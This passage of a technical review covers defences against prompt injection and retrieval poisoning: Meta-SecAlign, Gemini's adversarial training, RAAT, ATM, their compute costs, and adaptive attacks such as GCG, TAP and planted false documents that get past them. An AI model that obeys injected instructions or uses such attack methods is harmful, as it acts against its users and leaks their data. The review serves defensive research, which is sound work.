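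The table shows the separate effects of the two changes on Llama-3.3-70B. The first two columns give the share of tasks completed without an attack, and the last two give the share of attacks that succeed. WASP is a benchmark of web navigation, and InjecAgent is a benchmark of instructions hidden in text that tools return.

| Source of answers | Position of injections | AgentDojo tasks | WASP tasks | SEP attacks | InjecAgent attacks |
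|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 59.8% | 62.2% | 99.7% | 53.8% |
| Old model (SecAlign) | End | 6.2% | 45.9% | 12.4% | 0% |
| Model itself | End | 15.5% | 48.6% | 4.0% | 0% |
| Old model | Both | 15.5% | 48.6% | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | Both | 57.7% | 59.5% | 36.2% | 28.5% |
| Model itself (Meta-SecAlign) | Both | 84.5% | 59.5% | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Either change alone leaves the agent badly impaired. Training on answers from GPT-5, a much stronger model, preserves the agent's abilities but makes the defence far weaker. One plausible reason is that GPT-5 answers an injected instruction differently from how Llama would, so making GPT-5's answer less likely does little to stop Llama from obeying.

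The rise from 59.8% to 84.5% on AgentDojo is unusual for this training. The original Llama model often failed to produce a working tool call or got stuck in loops, and the training happened to fix this for reasons Chen and colleagues couldn't determine. On three other models, including the 2026 model Qwen3.6-27B, the share of tasks completed fell by one or two points, which is probably a better estimate of how the training affects task completion.

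The training also made the model better at treating instructions as text. When the task was to rewrite commands without carrying them out, Meta-SecAlign was correct 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the original model.

But the low attack success rates in the table are for attacks that weren't adapted to the defence. GCG, which was adapted, succeeded in 47.1% of attacks on the 70B model, compared with 53.8% for SecAlign and 98.1% without a defence. For an 8B model, the rates were 20.7%, 28.8% and 87.0%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers' strong adaptive attacks also succeed. They haven't tested hidden instructions that support one another across several untrusted messages, which an attacker could plant in a document collection.

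### Training Gemini on successful attacks

Google DeepMind searched for damaging attacks as part of training Gemini 2.5. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event, and the retrieved text contains an instruction to send the attacker private information, such as the user's passport number.

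The team prepared the training data in three steps:

1. They created varied conversations in which the model uses tools and has access to invented private data.
2. Automated attack programs searched for injected text that made the model follow the attacker's instruction, and the team put the successful attacks into the conversations.
3. The model answered with an added warning about such attacks. A classifier kept only the answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the attacker's.

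The team then fine-tuned the model on these answers and also applied reinforcement learning.

The tests had no safeguards outside the model, and the attack programs optimised their text against each version of Gemini separately. The programs made between about 1,600 and 12,500 queries to Gemini 2.5 for each successful attack in the table. An attack counted as successful if Gemini called the tool with the passport number.

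| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average drop is 47 percentage points, though other differences between the two versions of Gemini may account for some of it. Beam search, which adds strings of random-looking tokens, almost stopped working. TAP and actor-critic, which produce ordinary language, remained effective, and TAP was almost as effective as before in the calendar test. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues think Gemini 2.5's greater general ability also limited the improvement, because a model that follows instructions better can be easier to attack.

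They also tried 1,799 prompts with attacks optimised against Gemini 2.0. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. They write that they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was highly robust without the adaptive tests.

In the calendar test, a warning not to reveal private information, added after the retrieved text, protected the model better than the training did. With the warning, TAP succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. Without it, TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. But the warning could also block sharing that the user wants, and Shi and colleagues suspect that it works well here because the scenario is simple and the attacker needs only one extra action.

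They report no noticeable loss of general ability and cite Gemini 2.5 Flash's high score on a public leaderboard. That score doesn't show whether the model would have done better without the adversarial training.

### What developers publish about browsing agents

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a continuing loop in which OpenAI trains its browser agent against an automated attacker. The attacker, which is trained by reinforcement learning, can try an attack in a simulator that returns the agent's full reasoning and actions, then revise the attack before committing to it. Outside attackers can't see that reasoning. OpenAI then trains the agent on attacks that currently succeed. In one such attack, an email in the user's inbox made the agent send the user's boss a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office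 reply.

OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after this training, and it released the retrained agent with other new safeguards. It expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

The attack success rates that developers publish depend heavily on the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Anthropic's model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Some targets therefore seem to resist repeated attacks much better than others, and the rate for one attempt can't reliably predict the rate for a hundred.

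Safeguards outside the model can matter more than differences between models. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that combined many known techniques and had 100 attempts per environment. For the model alone, Anthropic reports attack success rates of 13.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. With improved safeguards, the rates were 1.9% and 1.4%. These are shares of all attacks, not of environments where at least one attack succeeded.

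How often hidden instructions succeed also depends on the type of task. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) reports no successes in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

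In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic reports large gains over Opus 4.8 in resistance to prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that the success rate in a Gray Swan test with 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The browser result is also evidence about training only if the test excluded the browser safeguards.

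Google has published less about its newer models. VentureBeat compared developers' safety documents in June 2026 and found no prompt injection results for Gemini 3, so those documents don't show whether Gemini had improved since Shi and colleagues tested it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) credits adversarial training against an automated attacker, GPT-Red, for Astra's better resistance to instructions hidden in outside content. The share of queries in which the model resisted rose from 96.23%, apparently for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, to 99.79% for Astra, so failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. The rate is an average over queries, so it doesn't show how often an attacker with many attempts at one target would succeed. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made a hundred would succeed at least once about 19% of the time. OpenAI doesn't specify whether safeguards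 outside the model were active in this test. The test attacks also came from GPT-Red, and the model may do less well against an attacker that works differently.

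## What does the training cost, and does it pay on stronger models?

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, because the training program has to find harmful documents and often trains on several versions of each question. An ordinary update on one question takes a forward pass through the model, which processes the text and computes the loss, and a backward pass, which computes how to change each weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so if a forward pass takes $f$ operations, the update takes about $3f$.

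### What RAAT pays for

RAAT computes the loss on four versions of every question, so its forward passes cost $4f$. The cost of the backward passes depends on which losses enter the update:

| Training on one question | Forward | Backward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version | $f$ | $2f$ | $3f$ |
| Worst of four versions, nothing else | $4f$ | $2f$ | $6f$ |
| Worst of four versions, with gap penalty | $4f$ | $4f$ | $8f$ |
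| Full RAAT | $4f$ | $8f$ | $12f$ |
| All four versions, no selection | $4f$ | $8f$ | $12f$ |

In Fang and colleagues' equations, the gap penalty uses the highest and lowest losses, so it requires a backward pass for each of those two versions. The classification task uses all four versions and requires a backward pass for each. The full method therefore takes $12f$ of compute, the same as training on all four versions without selecting any, but it scored 2.5 points higher on EM.

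Selecting the worst version saves computation only if the method drops some of its other parts. Dropping the classification task would cut computation by a third, and when Fang and colleagues removed it, average EM fell by only about half a point. Using selection alone would halve the computation, but they didn't test that.

These totals treat all four versions as equally long, but three contain two passages and one contains a single passage, for seven in total. If passages make up most of the text, training on all four versions takes closer to seven times than four times as much compute as training on the gold passage alone.

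Even so, the run was small. Fang and colleagues used four 80 GB A100 graphics processors (GPUs) for two passes over 4,500 questions. They don't report how long it took. By a common rule of thumb, a forward pass takes two operations per parameter per token, so the run would need about $8 \times 10^{17}$ operations if every text reached the 512-token limit. One A100 at a third of its top speed could do that in about two hours, although the real run probably took longer because of overheads.

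Fang and colleagues argue that their method, RAAT, also reduces experimentation. With a fixed mixture of noise, developers have to find the right types and proportions by trial and error, and a bad mixture can make the model worse. But RAAT has three weights to set, and training equally on all four versions doesn't require choosing proportions either.

### What a round of ATM pays for

ATM costs more because it trains two models and one of them has to write documents. Suppose each question has five retrieved documents and the attacker writes five false ones, as in the main test. Let $u$ be the cost of a forward pass over one document. Both models have about seven billion parameters, so the same unit works for both. Ignoring the question and the instructions, one round costs roughly this much per question:

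| Step | Computation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The attacker reads one document and writes another, five times | $10u$ |
| Scoring | The generator reads each false document | $5u$ |
| Training the attacker | Forward and backward passes on two documents, and forward passes through the frozen copy | $16u$ |
| Training the generator | Forward and backward passes on ten documents, and a forward pass on the original five | $35u$ |
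| Total | | $66u$ |

Ordinary fine-tuning on the five retrieved documents would take $15u$ of compute, so a round of ATM takes about 4.4 times as much. If gradients from the penalty on changed answers also flow through the original list, the round takes another $10u$. The two rounds that gave the best results would take roughly nine or ten times as much compute as ordinary fine-tuning, in addition to the initial tuning.

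Writing new documents probably takes a larger share of the time than of the computation, because a model can process an existing document all at once but has to write a new one token by token.

Zhu and colleagues trained on two machines with eight 80 GB A100s each. They updated every weight in both models, which takes more memory than one GPU has, so they split part of the training state across GPUs. They don't report how many hours training took, but they list "relatively long training time" as a limitation and hope to develop a more efficient method.

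### Why the type of search matters

ATM's attacker writes a few documents and the program picks the most damaging. A token-by-token search takes far more compute. At each step, it uses gradients to suggest replacements for individual tokens and then tests many of them with forward passes. With 100 steps and 500 tests per step, the search for one attack would take $100 \times (3f + 500f)$, or 50,300$f$, while the update that follows takes only $3f$. This is why Chen and colleagues didn't use such a search to train SecAlign.

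Shifting the numerical vectors that represent the words takes much less compute. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass, so $s$ steps followed by an update take $3(s+1)f$, which is $6f$ for one step and $33f$ for ten. But the shifted vectors may not correspond to real text, and small shifts to an existing passage don't cover attacks that use a newly written one.

A learned attacker is a compromise between the two. It produces real text, and the compute used to train it is spread over all the questions, so each new attack takes little more compute than generating the text.

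### Paying again

Developers have to repeat the training whenever they switch to a new base model, because fine-tuning changes the weights of only one model. How much of the earlier work they can reuse depends on the method. Fang and colleagues published their prepared passages, so anyone can train another model on them without preparing new ones. ATM tailors its false documents to the weaknesses of one generator. A developer could start from the old attacker, but would have to run new rounds to find the new model's weaknesses.

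New attacks also require more training. The developer has to collect or generate examples of the new attack and mix them with old ones so that the model keeps its earlier resistance, so the training set tends to grow. OpenAI trains its browser agent in a continuing loop, which makes this an ongoing expense.

A new base model can come out before research on the previous one is published. The ACL conference accepted Fang and colleagues' paper, which uses Llama-2, in May 2024, about a month after Meta released Llama 3. So it matters whether the gains on an older model also appear on its successor.

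### The same training on a better model

In *Revisiting Robust RAG*, Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this directly. They fine-tuned two generations of Llama and two of Qwen, all with seven or eight billion parameters, on four question sets: HotpotQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and TriviaQA. They trained for up to three passes over the data on eight A100s. In the tests, the prompt contained the top five passages retrieved from Wikipedia, including any irrelevant ones.

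Most of the training strategies differ only in which passage they pair with each question. A "random" passage comes from the question's own top 20 results, so it is often on topic and may contain the answer, unlike an irrelevant passage.

Ding and colleagues also tested two adversarial losses, RAAT and a method they call invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM looks for a model that performs equally well in several "environments", such as gold passages, ordinary search results and noisy results. Their formula, which comes from a related method called V-REx, is

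$$R = \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

where $R_e$ is the average loss in environment $e$, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the differences between environments get. Suppose the losses in three environments are 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1. They add up to 2.4 and their variance is 0.087, so with $\beta = 1$ the total is 2.487. A model with a loss of 0.8 in every environment would have a total of 2.4, so IRM prefers it even though the average loss is the same.

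Unlike RAAT, IRM always trains on every environment, but its penalty can have the same side effect as RAAT's gap penalty. In this example, slightly raising the loss of 0.4 would lower the total if $\beta$ were above 3.75.

The table shows EM, averaged over the four question sets:

| Training | Llama-2-7B-chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21 | 34.78 | 29.98 | 32.96 |
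| Gold passage, other questions dropped | 35.62 | 41.36 | 36.23 | 38.36 |
| Gold passage, or else top result | 39.34 | 46.01 | 38.68 | 40.75 |
| Top result | 41.66 | 49.15 | 39.33 | 41.16 |
| RetRobust | 40.74 | 47.82 | 40.04 | 41.30 |
| Random result | 41.07 | 48.30 | 39.40 | 40.72 |
| Irrelevant passage | 39.82 | 45.87 | 38.27 | 39.72 |
| RAAT | 40.64 | 44.31 | not tested | not tested |
| IRM | 46.72 | 46.86 | 37.73 | 40.56 |

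On Llama-2, RAAT scored about the same as training on random results, and IRM was clearly the best method. On Llama-3, training on random results beat RAAT by 4.0 points and IRM by 1.4. Training on the top result, one of the simplest methods, did best. IRM scored barely higher on Llama-3 than on Llama-2, while every other method gained between 3.7 and 7.5 points.

Changing the base model also raised scores more than changing the training method. Llama-3 trained on top results scored 49.15%, higher than Llama-2 with any method. A developer with a limited budget would have done better to switch to Llama-3 and train it on top results.

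Ding and colleagues interpret Llama-2's large improvement after fine-tuning as greater resistance to noise. But much of it probably reflects the form of the answers, as on RAG-Bench, because the model's F1 before fine-tuning was 14.08%, far above its EM. Comparisons between the fine-tuned versions are more informative.

WebQuestions also counts for a quarter of each average, though it has only 278 of the roughly 25,000 test questions. Sampling error on a set that small is about three points. Without WebQuestions, IRM's lead over random results on Llama-2 falls from 5.7 to 3.7 points. RAAT goes from slightly behind random results to 1.4 points ahead on Llama-2, but it is still 3.7 points behind on Llama-3, so its decline on the newer model doesn't depend on WebQuestions.

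This may not be a perfect test of RAAT, because Ding and colleagues' description of it omits the classification task and they used a lower learning rate than Fang and colleagues. The missing task is unlikely to explain a four-point deficit, since removing it lowered Fang and colleagues' score by only half a point. The learning rate might matter more, although Ding and colleagues trained on far more questions.

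IRM's advantage on Llama-2 also did not carry over to other question sets. When Llama-2 was trained only on HotpotQA, IRM beat random results by 3.4 EM points on HotpotQA. On the other three sets, the difference ranged from 0.9 points in favour of random results to 0.7 points in favour of IRM.

### Why simple training might be enough

Ding and colleagues conclude that stronger models need less elaborate training because they already have the abilities it teaches. One of these is calibration, which here means that a model is more confident when it is right. They measured confidence as the average probability of the tokens in an answer. On HotpotQA before fine-tuning, Llama-2 was more confident in its wrong answers (95.8%) than in its correct ones (93.8%), while Llama-3 was more confident in its correct answers (97.5%) than in its wrong ones (91.3%).

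Llama-3 was better calibrated before fine-tuning, but training still had a substantial effect on its calibration. IRM had the largest effect, widening the confidence gap from 6.2 to 15.2 points, compared with 12.8 for random results. Yet IRM scored lower than random results on EM, so calibration is at best part of the explanation.

They also examined which documents the models attended to. In one example, the models trained with IRM, with random results and with top results all concentrated their attention on the document containing the answer, but the model without fine-tuning did not. This fits their explanation, but it is a single example, and they acknowledge that the precise mechanism remains unclear.

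A simpler explanation is that training works best when its passages resemble those in the test. The test prompts contained ordinary search results, and so does training on either the top result or a random one from the top 20. RAAT spends much of its training on passages with swapped answers, which would rarely appear in this test. Ding and colleagues suggest that once a model is already robust, an adversarial loss can interfere with learning from clean, relevant passages.

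The results also don't vary consistently with the strength of the model. Among the fine-tuned versions of Llama-2, the best and worst averages are 11.1 points apart, compared with 7.8 for Llama-3. The gap narrows for Qwen too, from 3.8 points for the older model to 2.9 for the newer one. But the older Qwen model has a smaller gap than Llama-3, even though it is weaker.

Ding and colleagues tested larger and smaller models as well, but only with four ways of choosing passages: RetRobust, top result, gold passage and random result. This table gives EM on Natural Questions:

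| Model | Gold passage | Random result | Best minus worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 19.32 | 16.27 | 3.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 25.61 | 24.63 | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.08 | 29.34 | 0.74 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.52 | 43.87 | 2.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.29 | 36.09 | 0.80 |
| Llama-2-70B | 39.23 | 40.39 | 2.26 |
| Llama-3-70B | 44.80 | 43.71 | 2.34 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.86 | 39.95 | 1.13 |

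Gold passages worked better for the small models, and random results worked better for all the large ones except Llama-3-70B. The choice mattered most for the smallest model, but the gap between the two options doesn't shrink steadily as models get larger. It depends more on the model family, and is two to three points for Llama and Mistral and about one point for Qwen.

This comparison did not include RAAT or IRM, so all the evidence that adversarial losses are no longer worthwhile on stronger models comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters. For RAAT, it comes from only two of those models. Ding and colleagues describe ATM but didn't test it.

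### The missing attacker

The study's most important limit is that it didn't test models under attack. Ding and colleagues measured how models cope with a retriever's ordinary mistakes, whereas adversarial training is supposed to help most with the worst documents. In normal use on Llama-3, RAAT scored about four EM points lower than random results, but the study doesn't show how much it might help under attack.

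Whether that is a good trade depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a share $p$ of questions comes with planted documents, and RAAT improves EM on those questions by $g$ points while losing 4.0 points on the rest. Average EM rises only if $gp > 4.0(1-p)$. If one question in ten is attacked, the gain must exceed 36 points. If one in a hundred is, it must exceed 396 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale.

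Training has clearly helped newer models, at least small ones, handle false passages. Llama-3.2-3B is newer than Ding and colleagues' Llama-3 models, but it was far from robust to false passages before Tu and colleagues fine-tuned it, and the fine-tuning helped.

### How newer models do without this training

If a model already handles retrieval noise well, there is less for any robustness training to gain. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested 11 models without any fine-tuning of their own. These included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. They used 1,891 questions, two retrievers, three document orders and between 5 and 100 documents per question, and they took the documents as the retrievers returned them. They scored three kinds of robustness:

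- how often an answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without it
- how often adding documents leaves the answer at least as good as with any smaller number
- how little the quality of the answer varies with the order of the documents

Every model scored above 75% on all three. This looks much better than Llama-2-13B's result in Yoran and colleagues' test, where a single random passage made the model's answers worse, but the tests are too different to compare directly.

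On the first measure, a score of 75% would mean that retrieval made the answer worse in a quarter of cases. On the third, a question that a model gets right with two orders and wrong with the other scores only 0.06, so an average of 75% would mean that the result changed with the order in about a quarter of cases. Cao and colleagues also point out that a model can score perfectly by always being wrong.

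To estimate how much accuracy was still available, they kept the best answer each model had produced for each question across the document orders and counts tried so far. This raised GPT-5's score by 8 points and Qwen3-4B's by 15, bringing the small model close to GPT-5. These gains are upper limits on what better robustness could add, because choosing the best answer afterwards also counts lucky guesses.

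Some of the robustness of newer models comes from the reasoning they do before answering. When Cao and colleagues turned off or minimised reasoning, the Qwen and GPT models became noticeably less robust, even on simple questions that need only one fact. Relying on reasoning instead of special training avoids the cost of training but adds the cost of extra tokens to every answer. Robustness was also much lower for long answers to customer-support questions than for short factual answers.

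*RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025), a harder test, gave much lower scores. It used recent reports on finance, economics and public policy, which models are less likely to know from training. The researchers either reworded the passage containing the answer through translation or deleted the answer from it. If the answer was missing and the model didn't already know it, the correct response was to say so.

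On these altered documents, nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 families scored between 0.363 and 0.506, where 1 is perfect. Size helped only up to a point, since Qwen3-14B scored 0.499 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.469. GPT-4.1 scored 0.438, lower than Llama-3.1-8B at 0.472.

The two studies are compatible because they count different things as failures. When a model doesn't know an answer and invents one after reading a useless document, its score on Cao and colleagues' first measure doesn't fall, since its answer without the document was wrong too. Zeng and colleagues count this as a failure. Their questions are also harder for the models to answer from memory.

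Neither study planted false passages, and the newest models in them date from 2025. Cao and colleagues cite another benchmark that uses real misinformation from Reddit. Every system tested on it did worse with misleading documents than with none.

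## How do trained models fare against attacks they were not trained on?

A model that resists the false passages it was trained on may have learned something general about false passages, or only how to handle those particular ones. Researchers can find out which with three increasingly difficult tests. The first uses the same kind of attack on new questions. The second takes the false passages from a new source, such as a different language model. The third is an adaptive attack, in which an attacker studies the finished model and keeps revising the passages until one works.

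Most of the trained generators and retrievers described so far were tested only on the kinds of attack in their training data, and even then the results can be uneven, as they were for RAGuard. Zhu and colleagues also tested ATM on new questions and new sources.

### New questions

Zhu and colleagues tested ATM on PopQA, a question set they had left out of its training. As in their main test, Mixtral-8×7B wrote five false documents for each question. The table compares scores on PopQA with the average for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ, which supplied training questions. Scores are again subspan EM, the more lenient form of EM.

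| Model | Average of the three familiar sets | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no fine-tuning | 42.67 | 38.62 |
| RetRobust (13B) | 55.55 | 48.34 |
| ATM, initial tuning only | 54.37 | 42.50 |
| ATM, one round | 55.79 | 51.42 |
| ATM, two rounds | 58.66 | 46.11 |
| ATM, three rounds | 57.51 | 48.92 |

ATM scored higher on PopQA after every adversarial round than after initial tuning alone, so some of the resistance carried over. But the gain over initial tuning was 8.9 points after one round and only 3.6 after two. Two rounds worked best on the familiar datasets, so a developer who used those to decide when to stop would have chosen the version that did worst on PopQA of the three adversarially trained ones, and that also scored lower than RetRobust.

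The score dropped after the second round, then rose by 2.8 points after the third. If the drop meant that ATM had begun to specialise in its training questions, the third round should have lowered the score further. Zhu and colleagues give a single score per round and no measure of spread, so these changes could also be chance.

### A new source of false documents

ATM's own attacker was a Mistral model. Mixtral-8×7B, the writer in the main test, comes from the same developer, and so does the larger Mixtral-8×22B. Llama-3-70B comes from Meta and is the least closely related of the writers that Zhu and colleagues tried. The table gives subspan EM on Natural Questions:

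| Model | Mixtral-8×7B | Mixtral-8×22B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no fine-tuning | 33.21 | 32.27 | 36.93 |
| ATM, initial tuning only | 49.73 | 51.52 | 43.32 |
| ATM, two rounds | 57.73 | 55.92 | 48.21 |
| ATM, three rounds | 56.06 | 57.51 | 49.20 |
| RetRobust (13B) | 50.46 | 58.56 | 52.29 |

After two rounds, ATM scored 9.5 points lower with Llama-3's documents than with Mixtral-8×7B's. RetRobust and the model without fine-tuning both did better with Llama-3's documents, so those documents weren't simply more misleading. Most of ATM's drop came from a smaller benefit from its non-adversarial initial tuning, which added 16.5 points with Mixtral-8×7B's documents but only 6.4 with Llama-3's. The benefit of the two adversarial rounds shrank less, from 8.0 points to 4.9. Averaged over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQ, the benefit of those rounds hardly changed (4.3 points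 against 4.2), although it was smaller with Mixtral-8×22B's documents (2.9 points).

RetRobust still did best on Natural Questions with both new writers. It is nearly twice the size of ATM's generator, so its lead may come from size rather than training. On TriviaQA and WebQ, ATM after two rounds beat it by 0.3 to 2.9 points with both new writers.

Neither test is adaptive, because a fixed language model wrote the false documents without feedback from the trained generator. If the generator resisted a document, that document stayed in the test and counted in the generator's favour. An adaptive attacker would have discarded it and written another.

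Zhu and colleagues also varied the number of false documents from zero to nine out of ten, and ATM's scores fell less than the other models' as the number rose. Adding false documents makes the attack larger, but the attacker still can't learn from failures.

### An attacker who learns from failures

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest adaptive test of trained defences so far. It tested twelve published defences against human attackers and automated methods that learn from the defended system's responses. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The test covered hidden instructions and harmful requests, but not false facts.

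Three of the twelve defences rely on training a model on examples of attacks:

- StruQ, a defence against hidden instructions, had limited hand-written attacks to a success rate of at most 2%. The adaptive attack succeeded in every case that Nasr and colleagues tried.
- Meta-SecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% against the fixed attacks in AgentDojo. The adaptive attack reached 96% in the same setting.
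- Circuit Breakers trains a model to resist jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get harmful output. The adaptive attack succeeded 100% of the time on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

The StruQ and Meta-SecAlign papers had already reported that gradient-based searches often got past their training, and the Meta-SecAlign paper also acknowledged other researchers' successful attacks. Chawin Sitawarin, who co-wrote StruQ, was also a main contributor to the study by Nasr and colleagues. So there seems to be little disagreement that a determined attacker can get through.

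It is still unclear how much harder the training makes these attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign provides essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. But they gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. An attack that reaches a 96% success rate on a trained model might need a hundred times as many attempts as on an untrained one, or the same number. That difference could matter a lot to a company deciding whether to use the training.

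They also followed the original papers in using different benchmarks for different defences, and they warn against comparing the rates. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so the high rates don't come from an automatic judge that was easy to fool.

Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the participants as a group succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

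Knowing the defence also helps the attacker. MELON, a defence that requires no special training, runs the model a second time with a different request and compares the two runs to spot hidden instructions. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of MELON and 95% with full knowledge of it.

### Would a search during training have helped?

Nasr and colleagues explain the failures by analogy with image classifiers. Training on a fixed set of prepared attacks, or on weak ones, did not protect classifiers against adaptive attacks. Searching for new attacks at every training step did protect them, but only against the range of attacks that the search covered. If the same holds for text, ATM should resist adaptive attacks better than RAAT or RetRobust, because its attacker keeps writing new documents during training.

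DataSentinel, another defence in the study, uses a separate language model to detect hidden instructions. Its developers fine-tuned that detector with a min-max objective to make it sensitive to adaptive attacks, and in their own tests it missed almost none. Nasr and colleagues evaded it in every case, and the system then performed the attacker's task with more than 80% accuracy, about as well as a system with no defence. The search for attacks during training apparently had not covered the ones that succeeded. ATM's search is also narrow, since it scores false documents one at a time.

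None of the twelve defences was meant to stop false facts, so their results are only indirect evidence about ATM and RAAT. Still, ATM and RAAT would probably not do much better, because a model can in principle ignore every instruction in retrieved text but has to use some of the facts there to be useful.

### What newer poisoning attacks achieved

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested false documents that were harder to resist than those of a fixed writer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, trained a small language model to write false passages that keep working after a system has reworded them or cut them into pieces. Their attacker can't query the target system and practises on a stand-in, so the passages are designed to survive common processing steps but aren't adapted to a particular target. With one planted text per question and Llama-3-8B as the generator, the system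 gave the attacker's answer 88% of the time. A filter for unnatural text would have had little basis for flagging the planted passages, because they were on average more predictable to a language model than the genuine documents.

Lv, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *RIPRAG*, came closer to an adaptive test. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker on whether each of its attempts on the target system succeeded. They tested it against three defences: rewording the question, searching with a hypothetical answer written by a language model (HyDE), and RobustRAG, which limits the influence of any small group of passages.

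*Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence and tests it against attacks like Confundo. One model turns the documents into short structured claims, another checks whether independent sources support each claim, and the model that writes the answer receives only the claims that pass. The paper compares this defence with RobustRAG and with TrustRAG, which scores documents by how well they agree with one another.

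The table gives attack success rates before and after each defence. The figures from Lv and colleagues are averages over three question sets and two generators, and those from Yu and colleagues are averages over five datasets.

| Defence | Tested by | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranking the passages | Hu and colleagues | 88% | 78% |
| Rewording question and passages | Hu and colleagues | 88% | 73% |
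| Rewording the question | Lv and colleagues | 81% | 67% |
| HyDE | Lv and colleagues | 81% | 58% |
| RobustRAG | Lv and colleagues | 81% | 25% |
| TrustRAG | Yu and colleagues | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| RobustRAG | Yu and colleagues | 27.5% | 14.3% |
| Cordon-MAS | Yu and colleagues | 27.5% | 2.1% |

Rewording and reranking helped only a little. RobustRAG did much better, even though Lv and colleagues allowed three planted documents against it and only one against the others. The attack could not have succeeded against RobustRAG with fewer than three. It still succeeded 14% to 36% of the time across the six combinations of question set and generator. Lv and colleagues don't make clear whether they retrained the attacker with each defence in place. If they didn't, a fully adaptive attacker might do better.

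Attack success rates without a defence range from 27.5% to 88%, partly because the studies used different questions, numbers of passages and measures of success. Hu and colleagues counted answers that contained the attacker's target, while Yu and colleagues asked a language model to judge whether the answer endorsed the false claim. An attack success rate of 25% with a defence in one study may therefore be a better result than 14% in another.

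Yu and colleagues also tried simply instructing a model to check for contradictions between documents. This lowered the attack success rate from 34% to 24% on two datasets, but the model could notice a contradiction while reasoning and still endorse the false claim. This is a reason for caution about the detection tasks in RAAT and in Tu and colleagues' method, because a model can get better at recognising false passages without relying on them any less.

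### When several false documents agree

In *ADMIT*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) attacked fact-checking systems. An attack counted as a success only if it flipped the verdict between "supported" and "refuted", so "not enough information" counted as a failure. With ten retrieved passages, five of them genuine, up to five planted passages flipped 65% of verdicts from commercial models, 67% from reasoning models and 80% from open models. Most of the models were from 2024, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, so newer ones may be harder to mislead.

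One defence, a classifier trained to spot fake news, labelled nearly all of the planted passages as real. Treating each passage as one vote on the verdict often made the results worse. Grouping similar passages before weighing them worked better but did not stop the attack. Agents that search in several steps were also vulnerable. The attack's success rate against them was 37% to 65% at first and rose to 88% to 94% as the number of planted passages increased.

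In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) spread a false claim across several plausible documents, each of which supports it slightly. They tested 108 configurations with two ordinary generators and no dedicated defence, and estimated the separate effect of each choice. Retrieving five documents instead of two raised the attack success rate by 7.6 percentage points on average. Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered it by 8.4 points, but poisoning that copy too raised it by 11.0 points, more than cancelling the benefit.

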